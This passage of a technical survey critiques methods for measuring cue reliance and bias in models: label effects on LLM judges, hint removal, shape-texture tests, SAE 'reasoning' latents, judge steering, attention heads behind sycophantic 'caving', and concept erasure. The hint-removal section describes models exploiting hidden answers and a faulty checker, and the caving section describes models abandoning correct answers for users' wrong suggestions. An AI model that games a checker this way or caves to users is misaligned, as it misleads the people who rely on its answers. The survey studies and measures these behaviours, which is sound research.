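Suppose an experimenter attaches the label "written by an expert" to one answer in each of 100 pairs. With the label, 20 verdicts switch to the labelled answer and 5 switch away from it.

$$\text{net shift} = \frac{20 - 5}{100} = 15 \text{ points} \qquad\qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{20 + 5}{100} = 25\%$$

The net shift measures a consistent pull in one direction, and the flip rate measures how many verdicts changed in either direction. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, at least 20 of the 25 would go towards the label only about 0.2% of the time, so the pull is unlikely to be due to chance.

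However, the label's meaning may not have caused the flips, because adding the label also made the prompt longer and drew attention to one answer. To check, the experimenter replaces the label with a neutral sentence, such as "This answer is in the blue folder", and 10 verdicts flip. Some of the 25 flips may therefore have nothing to do with expertise. Between 15 and 25 verdicts flipped with the label but not with the neutral sentence, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

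The direction of the neutral flips matters too.

| Neutral flips towards the edited answer | Neutral flips away from it | Net shift from the neutral edit | Net shift left for the label's meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 25 |

The last column assumes that the two effects add up. In the second row, most of the apparent respect for experts comes from attaching any sentence at all. The experimenter needs the net shift and the flip rate for both edits to tell these cases apart.

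The experiments with old and new labels avoid part of this problem because both texts always had a label, so merely having one couldn't favour either text. But Marioriyad and colleagues don't report a test that swaps two meaningless labels, so nobody knows how many verdicts would have flipped anyway. With 100 pairs, chance is unlikely to explain a net shift of 30 points, whatever the flip rate, but it could easily explain a shift of 4 points.

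*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) comes closer to a neutral edit. Five small open models judged pairs of summaries with the same content. The summaries had no labels, labels naming a source, the same labels reversed, or a "placebo", a credible badge containing no information. The placebo changed verdicts too, but it isn't fully neutral, since a credible badge suggests quality.

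Their main score is the share of all movement that goes towards the label:

$$\frac{\text{increase in the favoured verdict}}{\text{sum of the increases in the favoured verdict, the opposite verdict and ties}}$$

where any decrease counts as zero. The score says nothing about size. If the favoured verdict rises from 50% to 51% and the opposite one falls from 50% to 49%, the score is 1. It would also be 1 if the favoured verdict rose to 90%. Tapwal and colleagues therefore report the absolute shift as well. When they padded one summary with redundant text, judges that had to work through a list of criteria scored between 0.90 and 0.97, but the shift was only 9 to 14 points.

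With the ordinary prompt, the judges almost never declared a tie when they saw no labels. If that stayed true with labels, one verdict could become more common only if the other became less common, and the score would almost have to be 0 or 1. All five judges scored 1.00 with the original labels and about 0 with the reversed ones. Reversing the labels also reverses which verdict counts as favoured, so a judge that followed the labels would score 1 both times. Tapwal and colleagues take the scores as high sensitivity to labels, but they fit better with labels that pushed the verdicts in the same direction whether or not they were reversed, or with reversed labels that had no effect.

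### Removing a hint

Zhang and colleagues start with the cue in place and take it away. A model's reasoning counts as *shortcut reasoning* if its final answer passes only while a hint or loophole is present. They create three such situations:

- The prompt includes the professor's endorsement, which always names the right answer. They delete it and run the model again.
- They train the model on problems whose question number is secretly the answer, then remove the number.
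- They train the model with a faulty checker that also accepts any answer divisible by 5, then check the same answer properly.

The definition is easy to apply, but it misses some reliance. If a model copies the professor's answer to a problem it could have solved alone, it is right with or without that answer, so its reasoning counts as faithful. As with the OR gate, removing one of two sufficient inputs doesn't change the output. Having the professor endorse a wrong answer would expose the copying, because the model would then get an easy problem wrong.

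The definition can also count a model as relying on a hint that it ignores. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time with or without the hint, and its answers vary at random between runs. It will be right with the hint and wrong without it in a quarter of pairs of runs ($0.5 \times 0.5$). Zhang and colleagues chose hard problems that another model, Llama 3 8B, could sometimes solve, and answers to such problems are likely to vary. Running the prompt twice without the hint would measure how often the result changes by itself, as the neutral edit does for judges.

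The faulty checker has a similar problem. About a fifth of whole numbers are divisible by 5, so a model that has never learned the trick will still give some wrong answers that the checker accepts. The definition therefore includes answers that benefited from the loophole even if the model wasn't exploiting it. Zhang and colleagues use these classifications to evaluate a detector based on early confidence in an answer, so any misclassified answers also affect the detector's score.

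### Replacing the words but keeping the structure

HANS, a dataset that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, is a well-known test for reliance on surface cues in language. The model must judge whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor was advised by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The doctor advised the lawyer", but a model that relies only on shared words will predict that it does.

HANS keeps the words and changes the structure. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, do the reverse. They take causal questions from a benchmark called CLadder and replace the names of the variables with placeholders such as $X_1$. Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, a follow-up, gives a clear example. A husband sets the alarm with probability 77%. The alarm rings with probability 76% if he sets it and 26% if he doesn't. Is it less likely to ring than to stay silent? The probability that it rings is

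$$0.77 \times 0.76 + 0.23 \times 0.26 \approx 0.645$$

so the answer is no. Nothing in the calculation changes if "husband" becomes $X_2$ and "alarm" becomes $X_3$.

Yu defines the lexical gap as accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the placeholder versions. As with the net shift, flips in opposite directions can cancel out. The table gives Yu and Zhou's averages for five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters.

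| What the question is about | Original wording | Placeholders | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| what people observe | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| the effect of an intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| what would have happened otherwise | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

Nine larger models that had to answer immediately had an average gap of 6.7 points on questions about interventions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, had a gap of 3.2 points.

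The missing gap in the first row does not rule out the possibility that placeholders make any question harder, although Yu and Zhou argue that it does. These are yes/no questions, so a score of 50.8% is no better than guessing, and there was no above-chance accuracy for the placeholders to reduce.

The same objection applies to the control, a set of CLadder questions that already use made-up words as names. The average gap there was about zero, but one model answered "no" to every question about interventions, another answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three scored near chance. These low scores may be better evidence than the gap, because the models did worse on questions of the same type when the names were unfamiliar, and editing had not damaged those questions.

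Editing can damage the questions. Yu and Zhou publish three examples in which a model's confidence fell sharply, and the replacement broke at least two of them. One question gives figures for freckles and then asks about the chance of freckles. The edited version replaces freckles with $X_3$ in the figures but asks about $X_2$, which stands for "treatment". In another, the edit leaves "drink coffee" unchanged but turns "drinking coffee" into "$X_2$ coffee". Yu and Zhou understate the problem when they say that the method occasionally produces mildly ungrammatical phrases.

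The coffee question, which asks whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring, also fits poorly with their explanation that models answer from what sounds plausible. Few people would expect coffee to have that effect, yet the model answered "yes" to the original version, which is the correct answer given the figures in the question.

They report much larger gaps on two commonsense benchmarks, 29.6 points on CRASS and 18.0 on e-CARE for the larger models, but there they replaced *every* noun with a placeholder. For example, a question about whether a glass would have broken if it had landed on a pillow would become one about whether an $X_1$ would have broken if it had landed on an $X_2$, which no person could answer. The nouns are part of the task-relevant content, so these gaps are not evidence of surface-cue reliance.

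Yu trains models on both versions of each question to close the gap, but warns that closing it can't by itself prove deeper causal understanding.

### Cue conflict and suppression in images

Robert Geirhos and colleagues made cue conflict famous with a claim about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), for years the standard image classifiers. They used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. CNNs trained on the ImageNet photo collection tended to choose the texture, while people chose the shape. The usual score is

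$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of images the model classifies by shape and $n_t$ the number it classifies by texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that testing a model on images with conflicting cues measures preference, not reliance. The model may choose the texture only because it is more prominent. This is often the case in these images because the texture covers the background as well as the object.

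Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photos and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing the texture left ResNet50, a common CNN, with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape, left 83%. A 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, left 28%, compared with 76% for people. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. A ResNet50 trained with newer methods kept 62% with the 6 × 6 grid, so this reliance isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

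The 80% and the 28% aren't directly comparable, because the edits suppressed shape much more than texture. Burgert and colleagues found that this kind of smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. A model that depended heavily on texture could still do well with half of it. Shuffling also creates dozens of artificial edges, so some of the loss may come from the strangeness of the image. A neutral edit that adds a grid of similar edges without moving the pieces would help here too.

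The suppression results also don't refute the original observation. Suppose a model can recognise a cat from either its shape or its fur. It still recognises the cat when the fur is smoothed away, but may change its answer when the fur is replaced with elephant skin. Counterfactual invariance requires the same output for every value of the cue, including misleading ones, so a model that changes its answer here fails that requirement despite passing the suppression test.

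*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports other faults in the conflict test. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise because a model has become worse at textures, even if it has not improved at shapes.

The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all the ImageNet classes, the CNNs identified the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the test allowed only a small set of classes, the averages were 20% and 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second. The formula excludes answers that match neither cue, which made up about three quarters of the answers in the first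 case.

Kim and colleagues also fault the suppression study for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for relying on ratios. The second complaint is weaker because retained accuracy, though a ratio, keeps the cues separate. Their replacement benchmark tests shape and texture on separate images, using ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. This measures how well a model can use each cue, not which one it uses for an ordinary photo that contains both. Also, texture isn't a surface cue for a strawberry.

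## Finding cue reliance inside the model

A behavioural test can show that an LLM judge favours answers with an "expert" label, but not which parts of the judge respond to the label. Researchers have looked for those parts inside models. They have also had to check the names they give to latents, because a latent named "reasoning" may respond only to words like "wait" and "therefore".

### Latents that respond to "wait"

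Models that reason before they answer often repeat certain words. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model, and designed a score to find SAE latents active at those moments. Other researchers compare activations on reasoning text with activations on ordinary text, and call the latents that differ most "reasoning features". A latent that detects only the word "wait" could qualify under either method.

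Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents chosen by comparison. Their reasoning text consisted of worked solutions to maths problems, or of general questions answered step by step. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens, took a latent's highest activation in each, and calculated Cohen's $d$:

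$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on ordinary text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

If a latent averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2 on both, $d$ is 1. They kept the 100 latents with the highest $d$ for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

Comparing worked maths solutions with web text selects latents for topic as well as reasoning, so a latent for mathematics would rank highly. Comparing step-by-step answers with short answers to the same questions would have held the topic fixed and might have produced better candidates.

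For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it activated most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, or replaced random words with them. In other versions, they inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually come before them.

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect, depending on the combination, meaning a $d$ of at least 0.2 between the edited and the original text. In the 14 combinations that make up the main results, between 23% and 66% showed a large effect, a $d$ of at least 0.8.

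A latent can have a large $d$ and still activate much less than it does on reasoning text. Suppose a latent averages 0.1 on ordinary text, 0.3 after the tokens are inserted, and 10 on reasoning text. If the standard deviation is 0.2 in the first two cases, then $d$ is 1, but the latent has reached only 3% of its usual level on reasoning text. The classification also uses the strongest effect from all the ways of inserting tokens, which favours a positive result. A neutral edit, such as inserting three tokens unrelated to the latent, would show how much of the rise comes from disturbing the text.

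### A search for counterexamples

Some candidates didn't respond to inserted tokens, and Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. Gemini received the text that activated a latent most and proposed a pattern that the latent might detect. It then wrote two kinds of test case:

- text that fits the pattern but contains no reasoning, which counted as a false alarm if the latent reached half of its maximum on the reasoning examples
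- paraphrases of the reasoning examples, which counted as misses if the latent stayed below 5% of that maximum.

This went on until Gemini had three successes of each kind, or for at most ten rounds. Gemini then classified each latent using all the evidence. It accepted none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features, and rejected 236 with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others to formal openings such as "We are given".

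A latent can fail this test and still be a fairly good detector, because ten rounds of deliberate search may turn up three false alarms and three misses even for a latent that is right on nearly all natural text. Ma and colleagues say their definition of a reasoning feature is intentionally strict. The zero result would be more informative with a positive control, such as running the same procedure on latents for French text to see how often it accepts an undisputed label.

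They also give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to favour cues. SAE training penalises active latents, so weak signals tend to disappear. Suppose that reasoning text always adds a signal of strength 1 along a "cue" direction, plus a second signal of the same overall strength that varies with the wording and is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. In their model, with one latent per direction and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, the SAE sets latents below 0.2 to zero and reduces the rest by 0.2. The cue's latent keeps a value of 0.8. Most of the other latents go to zero, and by their theorem at most 5.4% of the second signal's squared strength survives on average.

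The result relies on the assumption that the cue has one direction and reasoning has many. If the model had a single direction for "this step revises an earlier one", the SAE would retain it as easily as it retains the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for the experiments, not as a proof about real SAEs.

### A cue detector can still help with reasoning

These experiments are a good reason not to call a latent a reasoning feature if three words can activate it strongly, but they don't show that the latent plays no part in reasoning. The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit respond to a surface fact, whether a token has appeared before, and still help the model find the right name. Similarly, when a reasoning model writes "wait", the word becomes part of its input, so a latent that detects it could help start a search for a mistake.

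In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein report a related effect. They copied the values of a small set of latents from a run where a Pythia model wrote out its reasoning to a run where it didn't. The model's score for the answer rose, so the latents affect the answer regardless of what they respond to.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering test, which doesn't settle the question. They added the directions of three candidate latents to Gemma 3 12B, each at twice the latent's maximum activation, and measured accuracy on competition maths (AIME) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

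| Benchmark | No steering | Latent 0 | Latent 578 | Latent 1053 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 26.7% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 20.2% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is substantial, although the abstract describes these changes as minimal. But the fall isn't evidence that the latents play a role in reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is worse than guessing, and the model may have stopped giving usable answers. A better test would ablate a latent while the model solves problems and compare the damage with that from ablating other equally active latents. Without that test, we know very little about the latents' role in reasoning, even though we know something about what they track.

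### Keeping the reasoning and removing the words

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use two examples to distinguish backtracking from the use of words like "wait". "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses a change of plan without that word, while "Please wait by the entrance" is just an instruction.

They suspect that SAEs learn superficial features partly because they encode one token at a time. Their main alternative, Mean-Chunk, averages the model's activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and encodes the average. They compared it with two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, trained on the same text and the same layer of Qwen3.5 9B. The test had three steps:

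1. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model, wrote 500 passages for each of five relations, including planning, induction and backtracking.
2. For each SAE, the researchers used 400 of the passages to choose one latent per relation. They set its cutoff so that at most 5% of 208 unrelated documents exceeded it.
3. For each of the remaining 100 passages, DeepSeek wrote a cue-free version, with the same relation but none of the usual words, and a cue-only version, with the words but not the relation.

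On cue-free passages about backtracking, the Mean-Chunk latent exceeded its cutoff 66% of the time. Both token-level latents exceeded theirs less than 5% of the time, although Temporal had the highest detection rate on the original passages.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also average the percentage of cue-free passages a latent detects and the percentage of cue-only passages it rejects. A latent that never activates would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage and reject every cue-only one. BatchTopK (46.6%) and Temporal (25.9%) both scored lower than that. Three versions of a design that combines Mean-Chunk with predicting the neighbouring passage scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is better but still too low to call the latents reliable detectors of reasoning.

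The test is also harder for the token-level SAEs than for the chunk-level ones. The cue-only passages had to contain words that had activated the two token-level latents, and the cue-free passages had to avoid those words. The test did not control for the chunk-level latents' own triggers in this way. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the test around the token-level SAEs. They defend this choice on practical grounds, saying that someone searching real documents for reasoning will often find it without the usual words.

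But a chunk-level latent might respond to a combination of words such as "blocked", "return" and "another". Such words are hard to avoid when describing a change of plan, so many would remain in the cue-free passages. They would mostly disappear from the cue-only passages, because DeepSeek had to discard the original events. The latent could then score well on both kinds of passage without detecting the relation. Searching for counterexamples based on the passages that activate each latent most strongly, as Ma and colleagues did, would help rule this out.

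Some of the difference also comes from the scoring. A token-level latent's score for a document was its highest activation on any token, so a single "wait" could decide the result. When the researchers averaged the activations within 128-token chunks and reset the cutoffs, BatchTopK rejected 24 percentage points more of the cue-only backtracking passages but detected 31 points fewer of the original ones.

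The evidence above concerns whether a latent tracks a property of the text. The model never computes the average over a chunk at a single position, so a latent may be a useful detector for a researcher without the model using it. Steering with Mean-Chunk latents did move the model's text towards the latents' descriptions, using the best of several steering strengths for each latent. It remains to be shown that steering the backtracking latent makes a model reconsider a wrong step, or that ablating the latent prevents such reconsideration.

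### A direction that changes a judge's score

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigates why language models that score answers from 1 to 10 follow cues, starting with their behaviour and then looking inside the models. The researchers collected answers to 4,500 questions and attached seven types of cue, most with a favourable and an unfavourable version. For example, one cue attributed the answer to GPT-4 or to the much weaker GPT-2, and another claimed that most reviewers had found it helpful or unhelpful.

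Unfavourable cues lowered the average score given by each of the seven judges, by 0.36 to 0.94 points. Favourable cues mostly had little effect, and some lowered the score. In Llama 3.1 8B, a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by an average of 1.56 points across nine benchmarks. A note that 92% found it *helpful* also lowered the score, by about 0.46 points. Some of the drop may therefore come from including any note about reviewers, and testing a neutral note would show how much.

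Xu and colleagues examined the activations of three judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. They selected pairs of inputs where the cue had shifted the score strongly in the expected direction, using a threshold of two points. For each pair, they subtracted the last-token activation without the cue from the one with it. They summarised these differences as a steering direction $v$.

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations for an answer without a cue gave the answer the kind of score that the cue would have produced. Subtracting it from the activations for answers with a cue returned the scores almost to normal. At least 93% of the judge's outputs were still valid scores. Because $v$ comes from differences that real cues produce, it is less likely to activate a dormant pathway than a direction found by DAS, which searches for whatever changes the output.

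Two controls help to interpret the effect:

- Random directions of the same length shifted the scores at least ten times less, according to Xu and colleagues.
- The direction for a different cue shifted them 2 to 2.5 times less than the cue's own direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one.

These figures are not quite consistent. Multiplying the ratios in the second control makes the cue's own direction 5.6 to 11 times as effective as a random one, so a factor of ten is near the top of the range. Random directions are also an easy control to beat, because activations have thousands of dimensions and most random directions hardly affect the score.

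The swapped directions are more informative. Steering with another cue's direction had 40 to 50% of the effect of steering with the cue's own. Xu and colleagues conclude that the cues don't all act through one shared axis for the score. But we would also expect this result if each direction combined something specific to the cue with a general push towards low scores. Such a mixture is likely, because they selected pairs in which the score changed substantially. For the unfavourable reviewer note, they also steered at layer 31 of a 32-layer model, where little computation remains before the model outputs the score.

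To check for this, a researcher could subtract $v$ from the activations for bad answers that have no cue. If $v$ represents only the cue's influence, their scores should stay low. If the scores rise, the intervention has made the judge score answers more leniently without making it fairer. Xu and colleagues limited how much steering could change the ranking of the answers, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because raising every score by one point would leave the ranking unchanged.

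### Predicting unfair scores

Xu and colleagues also used their directions to predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. They measured how far each activation lay along the directions and fitted a logistic regression to these values. On three benchmarks held out of training, the regression reached an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more flexible predictor did better on benchmarks seen in training (0.93) but worse on the three held-out ones (0.75).

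This is good evidence that the directions carry over to new questions. It is weaker evidence that they carry over to new cues, because the same seven types appeared in training and testing. These types differ greatly in strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unfavourable reviewer note lowered the score by 1.56 points on average, while a change of tone lowered it by only 0.07. A predictor could therefore do better than chance by recognising the type of cue, with no other information about the judge's state. A harder test would leave one type of cue out of training and use it only for testing.

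The comparison with text is also uneven. A language model that read the questions and answers scored 0.63, but unlike the logistic regression, it wasn't trained on the judge's past scores. A text classifier trained on the same scores would show how much the activations add.

The steering results support the claim that a feature affects the output. Xu and colleagues say only that the direction is sufficient to change the score, and leave open whether the judge normally uses it. To test whether the bias depends on the direction, one could remove it and check that cues no longer affect the score while answer quality still does. Path patching from the cue's tokens could then identify the heads and MLPs that write to the direction, which is the first step towards finding a circuit.

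### Eight heads and four kinds of hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, start with components instead of directions. They gave models multiple-choice questions with one of four cues that point to a wrong option:

- a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- an earlier example containing the same question with the wrong answer.

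A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option when the cue is present. Models tuned as assistants caved at rates from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue.

To find the attention heads responsible, they replaced each head's output at the last token, one head at a time, with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many of the answers changed by the cue this reversed, then patched the top eight together on other questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, patching these eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the changed answers across the four cues. Patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the effect involved more heads.

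A pooled figure could hide a cue that works differently, so they also left one cue out when selecting the heads, then tested the heads on that cue. In the two models they tried, these heads still reversed between 60% and 98% of the changed answers. This is strong evidence that the four cues depend on many of the same heads.

However, the four cues may share the eight heads simply because every answer to a multiple-choice question passes through them. At the last token, the model is about to output a letter, and some of these heads may carry whichever letter it has chosen. The model answered correctly without the cue, so the patch may insert the right letter in addition to removing the cue's influence. Gupta and colleagues found that the heads play only a modest role when models answer in free text, which fits this explanation.

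Taking the replacement outputs from a different question without a cue would help show whether the heads carry the cue's influence or the chosen letter. The model should return to the original right answer in the first case and switch to the other question's right letter in the second.

The word "circuit" in the title also implies that the connections between the heads are known. Gupta and colleagues divide the heads into readers, which attend mostly to the letter of the cued option, and writers, which mostly attend elsewhere but strongly affect the answer. They tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma 2 2B, where the writers also passed on the effect of three random heads. So far, the evidence supports a list of heads that matter for several cues.

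Copying the heads' outputs from a run with a cue into a run without one would test whether the heads are enough to make the model change its answer. A full-circuit claim would also require ablating everything outside the circuit and explaining the 8 to 31% of changed answers that intervening on the eight heads didn't reverse.

### How post-training affects these heads

Developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards it for good responses. A common theory is that these stages teach models to follow cues, because human raters like agreement.

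Comparing base models with assistants in a chat format seems to confirm this, but four of the six base models answered hardly any questions correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When both versions read plain text, the base models caved often, and post-training significantly *reduced* caving in four of the six.

Gupta and colleagues then copied the query and output weights of the readers and writers from base models into the corresponding assistants. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights affect what it writes. Caving barely changed. Copying the early layers of an SFT model into its base model, as a positive control, did increase caving, so such copies can have an effect. The difference between the base model and the assistant therefore isn't in the copied weights, though it could be in the other layers that supply the heads' input.

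Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without any cues. This was enough to make it cave in chat format as often as an SFT model trained on 939,000 examples, and patching the eight heads reversed between 54% and 73% of the changed answers. But the fine-tuned models answered only 48 to 54% of questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73% for the SFT model. Gupta and colleagues counted every choice of the cued option as caving in this experiment, even on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so weaker performance may account for some of the caving.

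The final RL stage made cues more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out where this happens, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the DPO and RL versions of two models in six middle layers, just below the readers. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved its influence on each version 61 to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

One of those models, Tulu 3 8B, initially failed a control specified in advance. Random sets of layers that included layer 17, which contains the main writer, had about as much effect as the chosen six. A second round of controls excluded layer 17, and all 20 random sets for each model then moved the effect by less than 30%. Excluding the layer that caused the failure made the control easier to pass, so the Tulu results are compatible with a change that acts through either the middle layers or layer 17. Adjusting attention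 only at the readers had no such effect in Tulu and moved less than half of the difference in the other model, OLMo 2 7B. RL therefore seems to act largely outside the readers.

It may also be misleading to call this mechanism a *bias* circuit. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma 2 2B's attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its normal strength, they eliminated 75% of the caving that the suggestion caused. When the suggestion was correct, the same change eliminated 76% of the resulting gain in accuracy. They made this change in every layer, so the result doesn't show that the shared heads carry correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones. Patching those heads on questions with correct suggestions would test that directly.

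## What it takes to show that a bias has been removed

Gupta and colleagues eliminated three quarters of the caving that a suggested answer caused in Gemma 2 2B, which nobody would call removal. It is harder to say what an experiment has to show before "removed" is the right word. Researchers use it for at least four results:

1. The score on a bias benchmark falls.
2. The output no longer changes when someone changes the attribute in the input.
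3. A given class of probe can no longer read the attribute from the activations.
4. The model no longer uses the attribute by any route.

A developer who wants to run the model on new data needs the fourth result, and none of the other three implies it.

### How a biased model can pass

A model that scores job applications and is supposed to ignore gender might give women 10 points more than equally qualified men for nursing jobs and 10 points less for engineering jobs. A benchmark with equal numbers of both jobs would report an average gap of zero. An intervention could therefore bring the benchmark score to zero by reversing the bias in half the jobs.

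Suppose the model deducts 2 points for a woman's name and 3 points for a degree from a women's college, and someone removes the first deduction. Replacing "Emily" with "Greg" no longer changes the score. But if 10% of female applicants went to women's colleges, women still lose 0.3 points on average.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, ran into a similar problem when they tried to remove the effect of race from the predictions of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The predictions were about urinary infections in young children and about reoffending. To measure the effect of race, they either flipped the race entry alone or also used a language model to choose and change other entries that race might affect. Steering reduced the total effect in seven of eight combinations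 of steering vector and dataset, but raised it by 0.165 on a probability scale in the eighth.

The reductions came mostly from what Anderson and colleagues call the direct effect, while the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several settings. They interpret the indirect effect as race acting through correlated features, but their formulas define it as the part of race's effect that passes through the steered layer. On either reading, race still affected the predictions through a path that steering hadn't blocked.

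For the third result, suppose that one activation takes four values, with these frequencies:

| Activation | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Men | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

Suppose a value is either −1 or 3 for one gender and either −3 or 1 for the other, and averages 0 for both. If there are equally many women and men, a linear probe trained by logistic regression will give everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. But the value identifies a person's gender perfectly, and an MLP with only a few neurons can map each pair of values to a different output.

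The fourth result doesn't require the third, either. A model that also writes letters to the applicants needs information about which pronouns to use, but that information need not affect anyone's score.

### Erasing a direction

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed early on that gender can remain recoverable even when a bias score is low. It examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, which are vectors, one for each word, that language systems used widely before transformers. The methods substantially reduced bias by their own definition, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. For example, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but still be close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer". Gonen and Goldberg could recover gender from such distances, and concluded that the methods were "mostly hiding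 the bias, not removing it".

Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, aims directly at what a probe can read:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations.
2. Remove each activation's component along the classifier's weight vector $w$, so that $h$ becomes $h - \frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}w$.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

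Each round removes one dimension, along with anything else the model encoded there.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier on the edited activations beats a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean activation. The proof that equal means are enough is short. A linear classifier outputs $b + w^\top h$ for an activation $h$. If the loss function is convex, as the usual ones are, the average loss in a group is at least the loss at the group's average output, which is $b + w^\top(\text{group mean})$. If the groups share a mean, this output is the same for all of them, so the classifier can't beat a constant guess of that output.

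Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For two groups, the formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the group means, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction averages exactly 1 more in one group than in the other, so the subtraction cancels the difference between the means. This takes a single step and removes a single dimension, and nobody has to train a classifier.

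### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The activation in the table above already satisfies the LEACE condition, so LEACE would not change it. A non-linear classifier would still predict everyone's gender correctly from that activation.

The guarantee about linear probes concerns their loss, not their accuracy. If we guess "man" whenever the activation is positive, we are right 75% of the time, although the means are equal. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, in general, equal means don't stop a linear score from ranking one group above the other. They add that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. If a probe scores at chance on that data, it was bound to do so, and the result is not evidence about new data.

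Later layers can also restore a concept that was erased earlier. If we erase gender from the last token's activation after layer 8, an attention head in layer 9 can copy it back from the name at an earlier token. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. They argue that non-linear erasure may be unnecessary because networks seem to encode features linearly. This assumption may fail for some features, and Sutter and colleagues found that tests of causal abstraction also depend on it.

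He and colleagues identify a further gap, which arises when the attribute is correlated with the task. A hospital might share processed X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide which patients have a chest tube. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without one. An activation that averages 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise will then average 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the rest, even if it contains nothing else about tubes. An eraser that makes these two averages equal without destroying the diagnosis has to lower the activation for patients with a tube:

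| Average activation after erasure | Tube | No tube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| All patients | 0.2 | 0.2 |

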